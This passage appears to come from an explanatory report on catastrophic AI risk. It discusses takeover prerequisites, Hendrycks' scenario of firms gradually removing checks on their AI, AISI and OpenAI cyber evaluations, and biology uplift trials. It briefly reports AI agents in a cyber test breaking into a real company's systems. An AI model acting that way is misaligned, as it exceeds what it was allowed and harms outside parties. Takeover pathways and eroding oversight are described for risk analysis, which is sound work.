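- **Highly capable robots.** Without them, it would depend on people for every physical task.
- **Automated production of AI.** Machines would have to handle the whole supply chain themselves, presumably including chips and power.

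The second and third items probably matter because a machine that defeated humanity without them would soon stop working, since nobody would be left to repair its power station. Smith admits he may be wrong, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He suggests restricting at least one of the three if people want to stay in control. Better arithmetic and logic are not on the list, because computers already have them.

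Smith's list is about an AI that acts against people on its own. None of the three items is necessary for a catastrophe in which people do the physical work and AI supplies a skill they lack.

Sceptics reply that power depends on much more than intelligence. The best mathematicians don't run governments. A machine that could outthink every general would not have an army, banks could freeze its accounts, and officials could refuse its permits. A new chip factory takes years to build, even if the design is finished quickly. Narayanan's example of factories that were slow to benefit from electric power fits this objection.

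This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine starting with no resources could suddenly seize power. It is weaker if people hand over resources voluntarily, the danger Hendrycks (2023) describes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his imagined future, a company first checks everything its AI produces. After months without having to correct anything, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose to their competitors.

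Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative, but it requires only that machines be cheaper and more reliable than employees, not that they do anything superhuman. The process would be slow enough for everyone to watch. That warning would help little, however, if every firm could see the danger and still profit from the next step.

### Cyber security

In cyber security, a machine can usually check immediately whether an attempt has worked. Failed attempts use few resources, so a model can try again many times. All the work takes place inside computers.

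The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. In the simpler exercises, a model must find data hidden in a deliberately flawed system. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

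A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

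The improvement at each step may have been small. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish the whole attack 30 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 per cent would double the completion rate to 60 per cent. Gradual progress on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden improvement on a long task, which leaves less time to react.

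The simulated networks were much easier targets than most large organisations. They were small, with weak security and no active defenders. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI has made a stronger claim about one of its own models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as "Critical" in cyber security, the first model to reach that level under the company's safety rules. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

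- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working ways to exploit them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the finding covers two kinds of software, whereas the first condition requires "many" systems. A frightening result also advertises a model's power. But the finding had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated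 to security.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical, the next level up, in about seven months, which gives a rough measure of warning time. OpenAI released its first High model in February. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the company confirmed that level 25 days later.

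OpenAI acted on the warning. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's work on stronger safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved in that incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

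Later warnings may leave less time to respond. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. The newest models passed nearly all of AISI's long tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, so these tasks can give little further warning.

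Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that attackers need more than skill to cause one. But safeguards may have stopped them, or criminals may have needed more time to learn what the model could do. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

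### Biology

A biological attack would require laboratory work, which a model can't do by itself or speed up much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help with such work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time without the usual safety filters.

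Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

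People with models got further through the intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hands-on techniques.

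Novices gained far more on biology problems they could solve on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts without models on three of the four tests that experts also took. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. Physical work probably explains part of it, though the tasks and scoring also differed.

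The models' advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that this advice was often wrong. They report that models from 2026 advise more accurately, so a repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

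Complete novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Even the newest models are weak at choosing which laboratory experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent to commit to the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, so an equally good alternative may have scored badly. Still, a poor choice wastes weeks when each experiment takes that long, and the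 model can't make up for it with another thousand attempts.

### Comparing the two fields

| | Simulated network attack | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | A model alone | Novices, with or without models |
| Date of the models | April and May 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| Main result | 3 of 10 attempts completed, then 6 of 10 | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| What the test left out | Active defenders and gaining first access | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |

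The results fit the idea that dangerous abilities appear sooner where a machine can check its own work and nothing has to be done by hand. They don't show how much protection the need for physical work gives, because the two tests differ in too many other ways. The first measured what a model could do alone, and the second measured how much a model helped novices. The first also used models that were most of a year newer. The two studies of novices make a fairer comparison, and they also suggest that laboratory work is harder than work on a computer.

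Neither the network test nor the laboratory trial measured the chance of a catastrophe. Both left out the obstacles that sceptics consider most important, such as defenders who respond and suppliers who refuse to sell. An AI that can complete a 32-step attack on an undefended network might fail against a competent security team. But a small, well-funded group might overcome difficulties that defeated 153 beginners.

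Physical work gives defenders more places to intervene. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access to AI models and checks on orders for raw materials. RAND's Sella Nevo says these defences should be built now. Britain has put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppliers can refuse a suspicious order, but attacking a computer network doesn't require ordering materials, so network defenders depend more on repairing flaws before an attacker finds them.
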